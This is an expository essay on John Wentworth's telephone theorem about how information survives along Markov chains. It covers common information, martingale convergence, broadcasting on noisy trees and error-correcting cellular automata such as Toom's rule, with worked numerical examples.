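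The first half of the proof needs the Markov chain, although the converse doesn't use it. Suppose the source is two independent coin flips, M1 is the first flip, and M2 is the second. Each carries 1 bit about the source, but they are independent, so a function of M1 can always equal a function of M2 only if both functions are constant. This can't happen in a chain, where M2 depends on the source only through M1, so two layers that carry the same amount of information about the source also carry the same information about it.

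The posterior summary is the smallest function that works, just as φ was, though any relabelling of its values would work equally well. In the row where every player reverses the bit, the summary is equivalent to the whispered bit for players in even positions and to its opposite for players in odd positions. Its value therefore stays the same all along the row, even though the whispered bit changes with each player.

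*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, the appendix to the review by Jenner, Lang and Chan, treats the case of exact preservation as trivial, because if M1 and M2 contain exactly the same information about the source, the posterior is automatically a quantity on which they agree. The proof is short, but the condition is useful for ruling out exact preservation. If two neighbouring layers have no suitable quantity on which they always agree, the step between them must lose information about the source.

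### The double Markov property

Information theorists call the one-step result the double Markov property, after the two chains M0 → M1 → M2 and M0 → M2 → M1. It is an exercise in Csiszár and Körner's textbook *Information Theory* (1981; second edition 2011). *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) cites it as problem 16.25, in the chapter *Source and channel networks*.

Later papers often include a proof of their own. *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points* (2012) expresses the property in terms of entropy. If both chains hold, there is a variable W such that

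H(W | M1) = 0, H(W | M2) = 0 and I(M0; M1, M2 | W) = 0

The first two equations make W a function of each layer, and the third means that, given W, neither layer gives further information about the source. Hayashi and Zhao (2026), in *Double Markovity for quantum systems*, construct such a variable by grouping the values of M1 that give the same distribution for the source, which again yields the posterior summary. They state the result for real-valued variables, so it doesn't depend on Lang's assumption of finitely many values.

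Hayashi and Zhao's main result extends the property to quantum systems. In quantum mechanics, two quantities may not have definite values at the same time, so a function on which both layers agree may not be well defined. They proved that both chains hold exactly when there are compatible measurements on the two layers that always produce the same classical label, and the source is independent of both layers given that label.

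The statistical version is at least as old as the textbook. San Martín and colleagues state the equivalence in both directions for general random variables and credit it to a theorem Dawid published in 1980. Wentworth's contribution in 2021 was therefore to apply the result to layers at ever greater distances from a source, and to interpret the quantities on which the layers agree as the abstractions people use.

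Statisticians asked a different question about the two chains, namely when they imply that the source is independent of both layers. This implication is called the intersection property, and it is important in graphical models because it makes several ways of reading independence off a graph equivalent. It holds whenever every combination of values of M1 and M2 is possible, because every posterior P(M0 | m1) must then equal every posterior P(M0 | m2). There is therefore only one posterior, and neither layer carries any information about the source.

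For a row of players, this means that if each message a player might hear could lead her to whisper any other message, however rarely, she loses information unless there is none left to lose. The flipped bit is an example for every error rate strictly between 0 and 1.

San Martín and colleagues give a similar test for jointly normal variables. Two groups of variables have no exact quantity in common when knowing one group leaves the rank of the other's covariance matrix unchanged. The groups can share a quantity exactly only if one determines some linear combination of the other with no uncertainty. In Wentworth's random Gaussian networks, every variable has its own independent noise, so this can't happen between two layers with no variables in common. A step between such layers always loses information if any is left.

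### Common information

The requirement that every combination be possible is stronger than necessary. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (Csirmaz, 2023) uses an argument that shows exactly which zero-probability combinations matter. The argument can be pictured as a table with a row for each value of M1 and a column for each value of M2. Cells with probability zero are crossed out, and each remaining cell contains the distribution P(M0 | m1, m2). If M0 → M1 → M2 is a chain, the remaining entries in each row are the same, because m2 adds no information about M0 once m1 is known. If M0 → M2 → M1 is also a chain, so are the remaining entries in each column.

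Now imagine a chess rook that can land only on the remaining cells. The cells it can reach from one another form a block, and they all have the same entry. In the table above, the two cells in the top row are one block and the two cells under z are another, so the source could have a probability of 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. If the rook can reach every remaining cell, all the entries are the same, and the layers carry no information about the source.

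Either layer alone determines the block, because all the cells in any one row lie in a single block, as do all the cells in any one column. The block in turn determines every quantity on which the two layers always agree. If g1(M1) and g2(M2) always agree, then moving along a row keeps g1 fixed and moving along a column keeps g2 fixed, so their common value can't change within a block.

The same object has several descriptions. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) calls it the maximum common function. Boege (2025), in *On the Intersection and Composition Properties of Conditional Independence*, joins each value of one variable to each value of the other that can occur with it, and takes the connected components of the resulting graph. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) uses a random walk that alternately redraws each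 variable given the current value of the other and never leaves the block in which it began.

The entropy of the block is the Gács–Körner common information of the two layers, which is 1 bit in the example. It depends only on the two layers, so it limits how much any source could send through that step without loss. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) restates the double Markov property in these terms: if both chains hold, the source is independent of both layers given their common information.

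A particular source may use less than the limit. Boege gives an example in which two variables are always equal, so they share a full bit, but are independent of the third. Similarly, if all the players write the message on the same yellow paper, they agree perfectly about the colour, but the last player learns nothing from it about what the first one wrote. The posterior summary leaves out this agreement because it distinguishes two blocks only if they have different implications for the source.

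Péter Gács and János Körner introduced the idea in *Common information is far less than mutual information* (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973). They considered a long series of independent pairs, where the two halves of each pair are correlated and each of two observers sees one half. They asked how much randomness both observers could extract from their own halves so that the results match. Gács and Körner proved that the observers can extract no more per pair than the entropy of the block, even if small errors are allowed and the halves are very strongly correlated. This limit is zero if the table has a single block, and it equals the mutual information only if the two halves are independent within each block. Their proof relied on deep theorems about ergodic processes, which Csirmaz's version avoids.

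The two measures differ in both games. When players flip a single bit 10% of the time, any two neighbours have 0.53 bits of mutual information and no common information. In the version with two bits, neighbours have 1.53 bits of mutual information and 1 bit of common information, and only the common bit survives over long distances.

*Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information* (2016) proves a data processing inequality for common information. Suppose that some function of M0 always equals some function of M2. M0 and M2 are independent given M1, and independent variables can be equal with probability 1 only if both are constant. So M1 determines the shared quantity. In a game of telephone, if the last player can name some feature of the original message with certainty, every player between her and the source could have named it too.

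A tiny change in probabilities can eliminate common information. Suppose that in the example with a, b and c, the value a leads to z one time in a million. The new cell connects the two blocks, so the common information between the layers falls from 1 bit to zero. By the exact theorem, the step is no longer lossless, but it loses less than a millionth of a bit about the source, which is too little to notice in an experiment.

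An approximate theorem therefore needs a looser notion of agreement, and the right one can be hard to find. For example, *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* leaves open whether an approximate double Markov property holds in general for algorithmic information, which measures an object's information by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The exact theorem doesn't cover the two-bit game either, because the garbled bit loses a little information at every step. But those losses shrink towards zero, and the players' posterior summaries get closer to agreeing as the row gets longer.

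## The telephone theorem in the limit

According to the full telephone theorem, the posterior summaries settle down in this way in every chain, whether or not any step is lossless.

Wentworth's original proof covered only the case in which the information stops falling at some layer. Lang pointed out that the information might instead keep falling, ever more slowly, and that Wentworth had neither precisely stated nor proved the theorem for that case. Lawrence Chan later proved that case for *Natural Abstractions*.

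Let M0 → M1 → M2 → … be any Markov chain whose variables are either discrete or have probability densities. Then there are functions f1, f2, f3, … such that

1. fn(Mn) converges in probability to some random variable f∞ as n grows;
2. P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | fn(Mn)) at every layer.

The posterior summaries are one such sequence of functions.

We measure how close two posteriors are by their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. For a single bit, posteriors of 0.9 and 0.82 are 0.08 apart. Convergence in probability means that, for any positive tolerance, the probability that the distance between fn(Mn) and f∞ exceeds the tolerance tends to zero as n grows.

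The limit f∞ is a random variable because different rounds of the game can end with different posteriors. In the two-bit game it has two possible values, one where the second bit is known to be 0 and one where it is known to be 1. The first bit is 50–50 in both.

### A proof from shrinking losses

The proof sketch in *Natural Abstractions* starts from the fact that I(M0; Mn) falls towards a limit. For any small number ε, there is therefore a layer beyond which the information falls by less than ε in total. Take any layer Mn beyond that point and any layer Mm further out. Then

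I(M0; Mn | Mm) = I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mm) < ε

Someone who knows Mm would learn almost nothing more about the source from Mn. Given Mm, the source and Mn are therefore nearly independent:

P(M0, Mn | Mm) ≈ P(M0 | Mm) · P(Mn | Mm)

The Markov property also gives an exact formula for the left-hand side, because Mm adds nothing about the source once Mn is known:

P(M0, Mn | Mm) = P(M0 | Mn) · P(Mn | Mm)

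Setting the two right-hand sides equal and dividing by P(Mn | Mm) gives P(M0 | Mn) ≈ P(M0 | Mm), so fn(Mn) ≈ fm(Mm).

Dividing by a small probability can turn a small error into a large one, so this last step needs care. One way to make it exact is to use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much a distribution P differs from a distribution Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = the sum over all values x of P(x) · log2(P(x)/Q(x))

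The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Conditional mutual information is the average divergence between the two sides of the approximate equation above. The factor P(Mn | Mm) appears on both sides and cancels inside the logarithm, which leaves

I(M0; Mn) − I(M0; Mm) = the average of D(fn(Mn) ‖ fm(Mm))

The information lost between two layers therefore equals the average divergence between their posterior summaries. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance between the summaries is at most about 0.59 times the square root of the loss in bits. For example, if all the layers beyond some point lose a total of 0.0001 bits, the posteriors at any two of those layers differ by less than 0.006 on average.

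This holds for any two layers, however far apart, which matters because the posteriors might never settle if only neighbouring ones got closer. Steps of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero but add up to infinity, so a probability that moved by ever smaller steps could still drift between 0.2 and 0.8 forever. Because the same ε covers all the later layers at once, the posteriors must approach a single limit.

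### A proof by martingales

A shorter proof gives a stronger result. Suppose an observer knows Mn and every layer beyond it. The outer layers tell her nothing more about the source, because anything they know about it came through Mn:

P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | Mn, Mn+1, Mn+2, …)

Moving outwards along the chain is therefore like forgetting one layer at a time, and moving inwards is like learning one layer at a time. On average, new evidence leaves a probability unchanged. For example, in the game with a 10% error rate, a second player who hears a 1 gives a probability of 0.82 that the original bit was a 1. Suppose she then finds out what the first player heard. There is a 0.9 chance that it was a 1, which raises her probability to 0.9, and a 0.1 chance that it was a 0, which lowers her probability to 0.1. The average is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, the same as before.

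A sequence of estimates with this property is a martingale, and when it runs from more knowledge to less, as it does here, it is a backwards martingale. *Martingales in discrete time*, from a set of Cambridge lecture notes on advanced probability, includes the theorem that every backwards martingale converges with probability 1. The limit is the estimate based on whatever is still known after all the forgetting. For the chain, this gives

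P(M0 | Mn) → P(M0 | tail) with probability 1

The tail of the chain is everything someone could work out from the layers beyond Mn, no matter how large n is. Deleting the first million layers would not change it. In the two-bit game, the second bit belongs to the tail, because every player knows it.

The convergence theorem is also known as Lévy's downward theorem. *Martingale Convergence Theorems* documents a version written in the proof-checking language Lean. It refers to Durrett's textbook *Probability: Theory and Examples* (2019) and describes a proof that counts crossings. If a posterior never settled, it would cross some gap infinitely often, for example by repeatedly falling from above 0.6 to below 0.4. By an inequality due to Doob, the average number of such falls is at most two, however many layers there are, so the probability of infinitely many falls is zero.

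Convergence with probability 1 is stronger than convergence in probability, which would allow the posterior in a single round to make large jumps forever, as long as they became rarer. The martingale proof also works when the layers carry infinitely many bits about the source. The proof from shrinking losses does not cover this case, because it subtracts one amount of information from another and needs both to be finite.

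The martingale proof also identifies the limit. If the source M0 has finitely many values, small changes in its posterior cause only small changes in its entropy, so the information that remains at arbitrarily large distances is exactly I(M0; tail).

### Agreement that may never be exact

The functions in the exact theorem always agree, but in the limit theorem they only need to approach agreement, meaning that the size of their disagreement tends to zero. A limit constraint is an agreement of this kind, which may not be exact at any layer. Wentworth's formal statement, in a comment below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (his September 2021 progress update), requires fn(Mn) and fn+1(Mn+1) to be equal with probability 1 in the limit. Jenner, Lang and Chan point out that this does not mean the chance of exact equality approaches 1, as a reader would naturally assume. That chance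 can be zero at every layer, as it is in Wentworth's own example of pieces of string copied with small errors in length.

A variation on the game of telephone shows how this works. The message is a single fair coin flip, but each player is more careful than the last. The first player gets the bit wrong with probability 0.1, the second with probability 0.05, the third with probability 0.025, and so on. Each step multiplies the advantage over guessing by one minus twice the error rate, so if e(n) is the chance that player n has the wrong bit,

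½ − e(n) = ½ · 0.8 · 0.9 · 0.95 · 0.975 · …

with one factor for each player. The product of these factors approaches about 0.65 instead of zero. The chance of a wrong bit therefore levels off at about 17.5%, and about 0.33 bits of information survive.

Every step loses some information about the original bit. Any player might hear either bit and pass on either bit, so the rook can reach all four cells of the table and neighbouring players have no common information. Neighbouring players' posteriors also never match exactly. The first player's probability that the original bit was a 1 is 0.9 or 0.1, the second player's is 0.86 or 0.14, and the third player's is 0.842 or 0.158. These pairs approach 0.825 and 0.175 but never reach them.

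The quantity that survives is the bit the row eventually settles on. The average number of mistakes in the infinite row is 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or 0.2, so with probability 1 there are only finitely many mistakes. After the last one, everybody repeats the same bit. This final bit belongs to the tail, although no player can be certain that she has heard it. The tenth player can be nearly certain, because the chance that anyone after her makes a mistake is about 1 in 5,000.

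Approximate agreement has to improve quickly to be enough. Wentworth wrote only that it must improve at each step and become perfect in the limit. Suppose player n makes a mistake with probability 0.1/n. The error rates again fall towards zero, but their sum is infinite, so the players never stop making mistakes and their advantage over guessing shrinks to zero. It shrinks so slowly that the millionth player still has about 0.002 bits. In general, if every error rate is below ½, some information about the bit survives exactly when the sum of the error rates is finite.

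### A random walk with two ends

Information can also survive inexact steps that never become more exact. For example, a counter starts on one of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, chosen at random. At each step it moves one square left or right with equal probability, unless it is on square 0 or 4, where it stays forever. The source M0 is the starting square, which has log2(5), or about 2.32 bits of entropy, and Mn is the counter's position after n steps.

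With probability 1, the counter eventually stops at one end. Let h(x) be the chance that a counter on square x will stop at 4. Then h(0) = 0 and h(4) = 1, and for the three squares in between,

h(x) = ½ · h(x − 1) + ½ · h(x + 1)

The solution is h(x) = x/4. If the counter stops at 4, it started on squares 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If it stops at 0, the same probabilities apply in reverse order.

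The two ends are equally likely, so the end reached has 1 bit of entropy. Given the starting square, the entropy is 0 if that square is an end, 0.81 bits if it is square 1 or 3, and 1 bit if it is the middle square. The average over the five squares is about 0.52 bits, so the end reached carries about 0.48 bits of information about the starting square.

| Steps from the source | Shrinking noise | Random walk |
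|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 bit | 2.32 bits |
| 1 | 0.53 bits | 1.57 bits |
| 2 | 0.42 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 3 | 0.37 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 5 | 0.34 bits | 0.68 bits |
| 10 | 0.33 bits | 0.51 bits |
| Limit | 0.33 bits | 0.48 bits |

In the random walk, neighbouring posteriors can match exactly only while the counter is still moving. A moving counter's position shows whether it started in the middle or on one of the two squares beside it, and its next position shows the same thing. Once the counter has stopped, the posterior keeps changing, because with more time it could have come from further away. If the counter is on square 0 after one step, it started there with probability 2/3 and on square 1 with probability 1/3. If it is there after ten steps, the probabilities for starting squares 0 to 3 are about 0.41, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, close to the limit.

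The chance of an exact match therefore falls towards zero as the posteriors converge, and it is already below 2% between the ninth and tenth steps. Someone who looked for exact matches would conclude that the agreement was breaking down.

### "Perfectly conserved or completely lost"

Wentworth's 2021 update, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, summarized the theorem as "all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". It added that only quantities that are exactly equal in two parts of a system can conserve information perfectly, but didn't mention that equality might hold only in the limit. Jenner, Lang and Chan criticised this summary as misleading to people who read nothing else about the theorem. They acknowledged that Wentworth knew about the problem, since his original post has a section on it. His later post *The Lightcone Theorem* (2023)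 restores the qualification by describing the quantities as conserved "in the long-range limit".

The slogan is false as a description of what happens to the source. In the random walk, squares 1, 2 and 3 can each lead to either end, so no yes-or-no question about the start can always be answered from the end, except questions whose answer never varies. The end only makes some starting squares more likely than others. In the game with shrinking noise, distant players have the wrong bit 17.5% of the time, so the original bit is neither perfectly conserved nor completely lost.

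The slogan is more accurate as a description of what happens far from the source. For any tolerance, there is a layer beyond which all the later steps together lose less information than that tolerance. In the random walk, for example, all the steps after the tenth together lose only about 0.03 bits. These later steps pass on the remaining information almost perfectly, even though the earlier steps may have been very noisy. Wentworth's original post also allowed for this early noise.

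### Whether the theorem is a tautology

In a comment on the original post, Lang gave what he called an uncharitable summary of the theorem. He said that keeping P(M0 | Mn) is enough to predict M0 from Mn, and that these conditional distributions get closer together as n grows. He called the first claim a tautology and said the second means only that a chain cannot keep losing information forever. He still found the theorem interesting, and said the proof had not been trivial to him.

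Lang is right about the first statement, which is true of any two variables at any distance. The second statement depends on the Markov property. If every odd layer were a perfect copy of the source and every even layer were blank, the posteriors would alternate forever between certainty and complete ignorance. This sequence isn't a Markov chain, because the copy in layer 3 can't have come through the blank layer 2.

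The mathematics of the limit was already known. Lévy's theorem is textbook material, and Barron (2000), in *Limits of information, Markov chains, and projection*, used the chain rule of information to prove that information and Markov chains converge. As with the exact theorem, Wentworth's contribution was to apply these ideas to abstraction.

According to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he first found the condition for exact preservation and abandoned it as a dead end, because he needed results about probabilistic systems and the condition seemed to apply only to deterministic relationships. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested Markov blankets, he realised that mutual information falls from one blanket to the next and so must approach a limit. Close to that limit, almost no more information is lost, which brought him back to the condition he had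 abandoned.

Wentworth was excited about the theorem mainly because he thought it could make abstractions easier to compute. Working out directly which information reaches a distant place requires high-dimensional integrals over all the noise along the way. Finding a constraint only requires solving an equation or an optimisation problem, which he expected to be hard but much more manageable. The pair of functions that make up the constraint would also store the abstraction compactly.

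But the functions the theorem provides are the posterior summaries, and computing those directly requires the same integrals. Lang suspected that Wentworth really wanted to replace the summaries with recognisable quantities, such as the volume of a box or the length of a message, but said he had no idea how to find such quantities in general.

The random walk gives some support to Wentworth's hope. The only exact constraint between neighbouring layers is that the counter is on square 2 at one step exactly when it is on square 1 or 3 at the next. This constraint gives no information about which end the counter will reach, and no exact constraint remains between positions two steps apart. But the equation for h gives the surviving quantity using only the rule for a single step. It requires h to stay the same on average from one step to the next, instead of requiring two functions to be equal.

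The equation was easy to solve partly because every step followed the same rule. In the telephone games, examining a finite number of players, even the first million, can't tell us whether the later error rates have a finite sum. We would need to know how the rest behave before concluding that any information survives.

Lang also objected that the theorem keeps the source fixed and moves the observer away from it. It describes what a distant observer can infer about the source, but someone at the source has to decide which details to ignore when predicting what happens far away. In the random walk, a distant observer only needs to know which end the counter reached. Someone predicting the end from the starting square can't ignore anything, because each of the five squares gives a different chance of stopping at 4. By Wentworth's 2020 definition, the smallest adequate summary of the start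 is the exact square.

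## How copying and error correction carry information through noise

In the telephone game with shrinking noise, part of the message survived because each player was more careful than the one before. A message can also survive when every whisper is equally noisy, as long as each player whispers to more than one person.

### Pieces of string

In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match the length of an original, then throws the original away. They do the same with each new piece, so there are four strings, then eight, then sixteen. Every cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The source is the original length, and layer Mn is the n-th generation, which has 2ⁿ strings.

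A single string becomes a worse and worse guide to the original. After n generations it has picked up n independent errors, so its total error has variance nσ², which grows without bound. The average length of a generation behaves differently. The first two cuts make two errors, each of which affects half of all later strings, and the average of two such errors has variance σ²/2. The four errors of the second generation add σ²/4, the eight of the third add σ²/8, and so on. The error in the average at layer n therefore has variance

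σ²/2 + σ²/4 + … + σ²/2ⁿ = σ² · (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This is always below σ². However many generations pass, the average is at least as accurate as one string cut directly from the original.

If the original length is itself normally distributed, the average is also a sufficient statistic. Swapping the two branches below any string leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the best estimate of the original must give every string in a generation the same weight.

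Neighbouring generations never agree exactly, because each new string has its own error. But their averages differ only by the average of the newest errors. Between the ninth and tenth generations there are 1,024 new errors, so the difference has a standard deviation of σ/32. It keeps shrinking in later generations, so the equality of the averages is a limit constraint.

The table compares cutting one new string each time with cutting two, when the original length has variance 3σ².

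| Generation | One new string each time | Two new strings each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 bits | 1.40 bits |
| 2 | 0.66 bits | 1.16 bits |
| 5 | 0.34 bits | 1.02 bits |
| 10 | 0.19 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 100 | 0.02 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Limit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Copying doesn't repair early mistakes. When two new strings are cut each time, half of the final variance comes from the first two cuts and persists in all later generations. Extra copies only limit how much later errors add. With d new strings each time, the variance approaches σ²/(d − 1), so two copies are enough for some information to survive however large σ is.

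### Bits on a tree

Copying errors do more damage to bits than to lengths. A copied length is still the original length plus the accumulated errors, but each chance of a flip weakens the connection between a copied bit and its source.

Suppose each player whispers a bit to d others, and each of them independently mishears it with probability e. Generation n then has dⁿ players. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, give the exact condition for information about the original bit to survive through all generations:

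d · (1 − 2e)² > 1

If the left-hand side is 1 or less, the information tends to zero. In 1995, Bleher, Ruiz and Zagrebnov settled the case in which every player has the same number of listeners, and Evans and colleagues extended the result to irregular trees. Spitzer had wrongly claimed in 1975 that such trees lose all the information at any noise level, and a counterexample by Kamae appeared in print two years later.

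The threshold is an error rate of about 14.6% with two listeners per player and about 21.1% with three. A 10% error rate eventually destroys the information on a single line, but some of it persists with two listeners per player because 2 · 0.8² = 1.28, which is greater than 1.

We can derive the condition by scoring each player +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0, then adding up the scores in each generation. If the original bit was a 1, the average score of a player in generation n is (1 − 2e)ⁿ, so the expected total is dⁿ · (1 − 2e)ⁿ. If the players' errors were independent, chance would move the total by roughly √(dⁿ), the square root of the number of players. The square of the expected total divided by the square of this random variation is (d · (1 − 2e)²)ⁿ, which grows with n if the condition holds and shrinks if it fails.

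Players with a recent common ancestor inherit the same mistakes, so their errors aren't independent and the original bit never becomes certain. *Survey*, Mossel's review of information flow on trees, gives a short proof that includes these shared mistakes. With two listeners and 10% noise, the square of the expected total settles at about 44% of the average squared total. The bound that Evans and colleagues prove then implies that a majority vote of any generation is right at least 71.8% of the time, and that the generation carries at least 0.31 bits about the source. On a single line, the twentieth player is right only 50.6% of the time.

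Below the threshold, even a huge number of players can't preserve the information. Evans and colleagues compare the tree with one in which every player in the last generation has her own separate line back to the source. The separate lines are at least as informative as the tree because their errors are independent, and together they carry at most the sum of what each carries alone. With two listeners per player and 20% noise, this sum is at most 0.72ⁿ bits after n generations. The twentieth generation has over a million players, who together hold less than 0.002 bits of information about the source.

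How an observer combines the reports also matters. With three listeners per player, she could take a majority vote within each family in the last generation, then a vote among those results, and so on up to the source. This works only for error rates below 16.7%, whereas a single majority vote of the entire generation works up to 21.1%. Voting by family does worse because it reduces each family's vote to one bit, which discards how close the vote was.

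### Whether the surviving quantity is always an average

Wentworth didn't know whether every limit constraint works like the strings, by averaging noise terms that are independent given the previous layer, but he suspected that it does.

This guess does not hold for every system. In the game with shrinking noise, each layer contains only one player, so there is nothing to average. The guess is more plausible for systems in which every step is equally noisy. The game with bits partly supports it, because a simple count of ones and zeros keeps some information at every noise level below the one where all information disappears.

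Even there, the count doesn't keep everything. Suppose each player has three listeners, the error rate is 10%, and the nine players in the second generation report these bits, grouped by family:

111, 100, 100

Five of the nine report a 1, but if both values were equally likely at the start, the original bit was a 0 with probability 70%. The first family probably inherited one mistake from its parent, while the reports in each of the other two families suggest that the parent heard a 0. The posterior summary therefore depends on how the 1s are distributed among the families as well as on the average.

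With more than two possible messages, the average can fail completely. Suppose the message is one of q symbols. A listener hears the symbol correctly with probability λ, and otherwise hears one picked at random from all q. (With two symbols, λ equals 1 − 2e, because half of the random picks are right.) The counts of players holding each symbol keep information about the source if d · λ² is above 1. Mossel and Peres proved in *Information flow on trees* that these counts become independent of the source if d · λ² is below 1.

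The full pattern of symbols can preserve information that the counts lose. With two listeners and λ = 0.6, d · λ² is 0.72. For two symbols, this is the 20% noise that destroyed all the information in the example above. But Mossel shows that if d · λ is above 1, as it is here, information survives when there are enough symbols. With a million symbols, two siblings almost never hold the same one by chance, so a matching pair very probably heard it from their parent. An observer who knows the family tree can work upwards from such matches, but someone who has only the counts can't tell which symbols belong to siblings. According to *Robust Reconstruction on Trees with a Growing Alphabet* (2026), the pattern can preserve information that the counts lose even with only five symbols.

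An ordinary average is a sum of terms that each depend on one player. Huang and Mossel (2025), in *Optimal Low Degree Hardness for Broadcasting on Trees*, allowed each term to depend on up to Nᶜ players, where N is the number of players in the last generation and c is some small positive number. Below the counting threshold, the correlation between any such sum and the source still tends to zero. Where information does survive, an observer can extract it with belief propagation, which computes the exact posterior by working up the tree one generation at a time.

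Mossel and Peres also built an extreme case from secret sharing, a way of splitting a secret so that a few shares reveal nothing about it but a larger number reveal it. For any number b, they constructed a noisy channel for which the second generation as a whole carries no information about the source when every player has b listeners. With the same channel, information about the source survives forever if every player has enough listeners. On a single line, all information about the source is lost after two steps.

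Averages still have an advantage because they withstand poor measurement. Suppose the observer also misreads each player in the last generation. Mossel reports that for any fixed set of symbols, enough misreading makes the counting threshold exact again, so the information that depended on detailed patterns disappears. *Exact Phase Transitions for Stochastic Block Models and Reconstruction on Trees* (2022) lists the same result. A distant observer with bad instruments may therefore have only averages left, although *Robust Reconstruction* shows that patterns can withstand some misreading if the number of symbols can grow.

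### Correcting errors in ordinary space

A tree in which the number of players doubles each generation soon runs out of room in three-dimensional space. Its hundredth generation has about 10³⁰ players, while the number of places within n steps of a point grows only as n³. The theorem for irregular trees replaces d with a measure of long-run branching, which is 1 for any tree that grows no faster than n³. The noise threshold is then zero, so any fixed amount of noise eventually wipes out the message. Players in ordinary space therefore have to correct one another to keep a bit forever, because copying alone can't preserve it.

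Probabilistic cellular automata model how copying and error correction carry information through noise. Each cell of a grid holds a 0 or a 1. At every step, all the cells update by the same rule, which depends only on nearby cells, and noise then changes some of the results. The state of the whole grid at step n is layer Mn.

For an infinite grid, checking a whole layer is too easy a test of whether information survives. Suppose all the cells start with the same bit and each one copies itself with a 10% error rate. At every later step, more than half of the cells are still right, though by a shrinking margin, so counting infinitely many cells would reveal the original bit with certainty. Researchers therefore ask whether a finite patch of cells still depends on the starting bit after a long time. If cells only copy themselves, that dependence fades away.

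Having each cell take a majority vote of itself and its nearest neighbours does not reliably remove errors, as Gács (2023) explains in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*. On a line, noise will occasionally produce an island of, say, ten wrong cells. Voting doesn't change the cells inside the island, and the island's two ends move at random, so the average time until they meet is infinite. In a plane, where each cell votes with four neighbours, a square island doesn't shrink at all without noise. If the noise is biased towards the wrong value, a large island grows.

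Toom proved in 1974 that a lopsided vote works. In Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour. Any island of wrong cells fits inside a right-angled triangle with the right angle at the bottom left. Each cell on the sloping side has correct northern and eastern neighbours outside the triangle, so it becomes correct at the next step. The triangle therefore loses its whole sloping side at each step, and no cell outside it becomes wrong. An island that fits in a triangle ten cells high is gone within ten steps. A little noise slows the shrinking but doesn't stop it, even if the noise always pushes cells towards the island's state.

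*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) shows that if the error rate ε is below about 3 in 10 trillion, the chance that any given cell on an infinite grid is wrong never exceeds 96ε. Simulations suggest that the rule works for error rates up to about 6%, far higher than the proofs cover.

Lopsidedness is the essential feature of such votes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) proved that when all cells update at once by a vote among cells in a three-by-three block, the vote preserves the bit under weak noise, biased or not, exactly when the set of voters looks different after a half-turn. Lake and Ro (2025), in *Squeezing codes*, describe another method, in which zeros convert their neighbours to the north and south, while ones convert those to the east and west. An island of zeros in a sea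 of ones becomes taller and narrower until it disappears, and an island of ones becomes wider and flatter.

Some cellular automata need noise to preserve information. Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained small neural networks to find new rules, and one of these rules keeps its stored bit only when some noise is present. *A perturbed cellular automaton with two phase transitions for the ergodicity* (2025) proves that another automaton loses all information about its initial state when the noise is very strong or very weak, but keeps some at a level in between.

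Many researchers believed that no automaton on a line could remember anything if noise could turn any value into any other. In 1986 Péter Gács, who had earlier introduced common information with Körner, refuted this with an automaton that simulates a more reliable copy of itself, which simulates another, and so on without end. According to Lake and Ro, Gács's automaton is so complicated that even running it on a computer has proved too daunting. In nearly all known memories of this kind, the stored bit is the value that most cells hold, but his is one of the exceptions.

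The results above are for infinite grids. On a finite grid, the remaining information always falls to zero in the limit of long times, because noise can by chance change every cell at once and so turn any state into any other. But this can take a very long time. Ray, Laflamme and Kubica (2023), in *Protecting information via probabilistic cellular automata*, simulated a relative of Toom's rule on finite grids. With unbiased noise and an error rate below about 10%, the average lifetime of the bit grew exponentially with the grid's side length. At the critical noise level, it grew only roughly as the square of the side length.

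They found that with noise that favours one value, above the critical level, enlarging the grid helps only up to a certain size. Beyond that, the bit fails sooner, presumably because there are more places for a fatal island to start.

### Asking again, and seeing a star

Error correction also led one reader to object that the telephone theorem is too strict in requiring every layer to carry the information. The reader pointed out to Wentworth that someone who misses a remark can ask the speaker to repeat it, perhaps a month later, and that a person can have an insight, lose it, have it again and publish it in a book. In both cases, the information seems to vanish from several layers and then come back.

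The data processing inequality rules out such a return, so the layers in these stories are incomplete. Suppose a listener mishears a bit 10% of the time. After one hearing, she has 0.53 bits of information about it. If she asks for it twice more and takes the majority of the three, she is wrong only 2.8% of the time and has about 0.82 bits. Her memory can't be a Markov blanket by itself, because it gained information about the source from somewhere else. The blanket must also include the speaker's memory, which held the whole bit throughout. If the speaker forgets the bit and no other record exists, asking again gives her no more information about it.

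For the insight too, the blanket has to include whatever led the person to it a second time, such as old notes or the original evidence. The reader suggested that layers need only the ability to recover the information, which is what the theorem requires. A layer can hold the information in any form, even scattered over many places and hard to decode. This makes real layers difficult to draw, because one overlooked notebook can invalidate them.

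Another reader objected that information can travel a long way in a single hop. Light from a star ten light-years away reaches the eye directly. If someone photographed the star a century ago, a person looking at the picture today receives information that has traveled ten light-years over 110 years in two hops.

Wentworth replied that both hops contain many layers. The light has to pass through every part of the space between, where it might fade or hit something, and the photograph has to survive every year, when it could be damaged. The journey feels like one hop because almost nothing is lost at each step and the information keeps the same form. Drawing the journey as a single long arrow doesn't change this, because the value the arrow carries then belongs to every layer it crosses.

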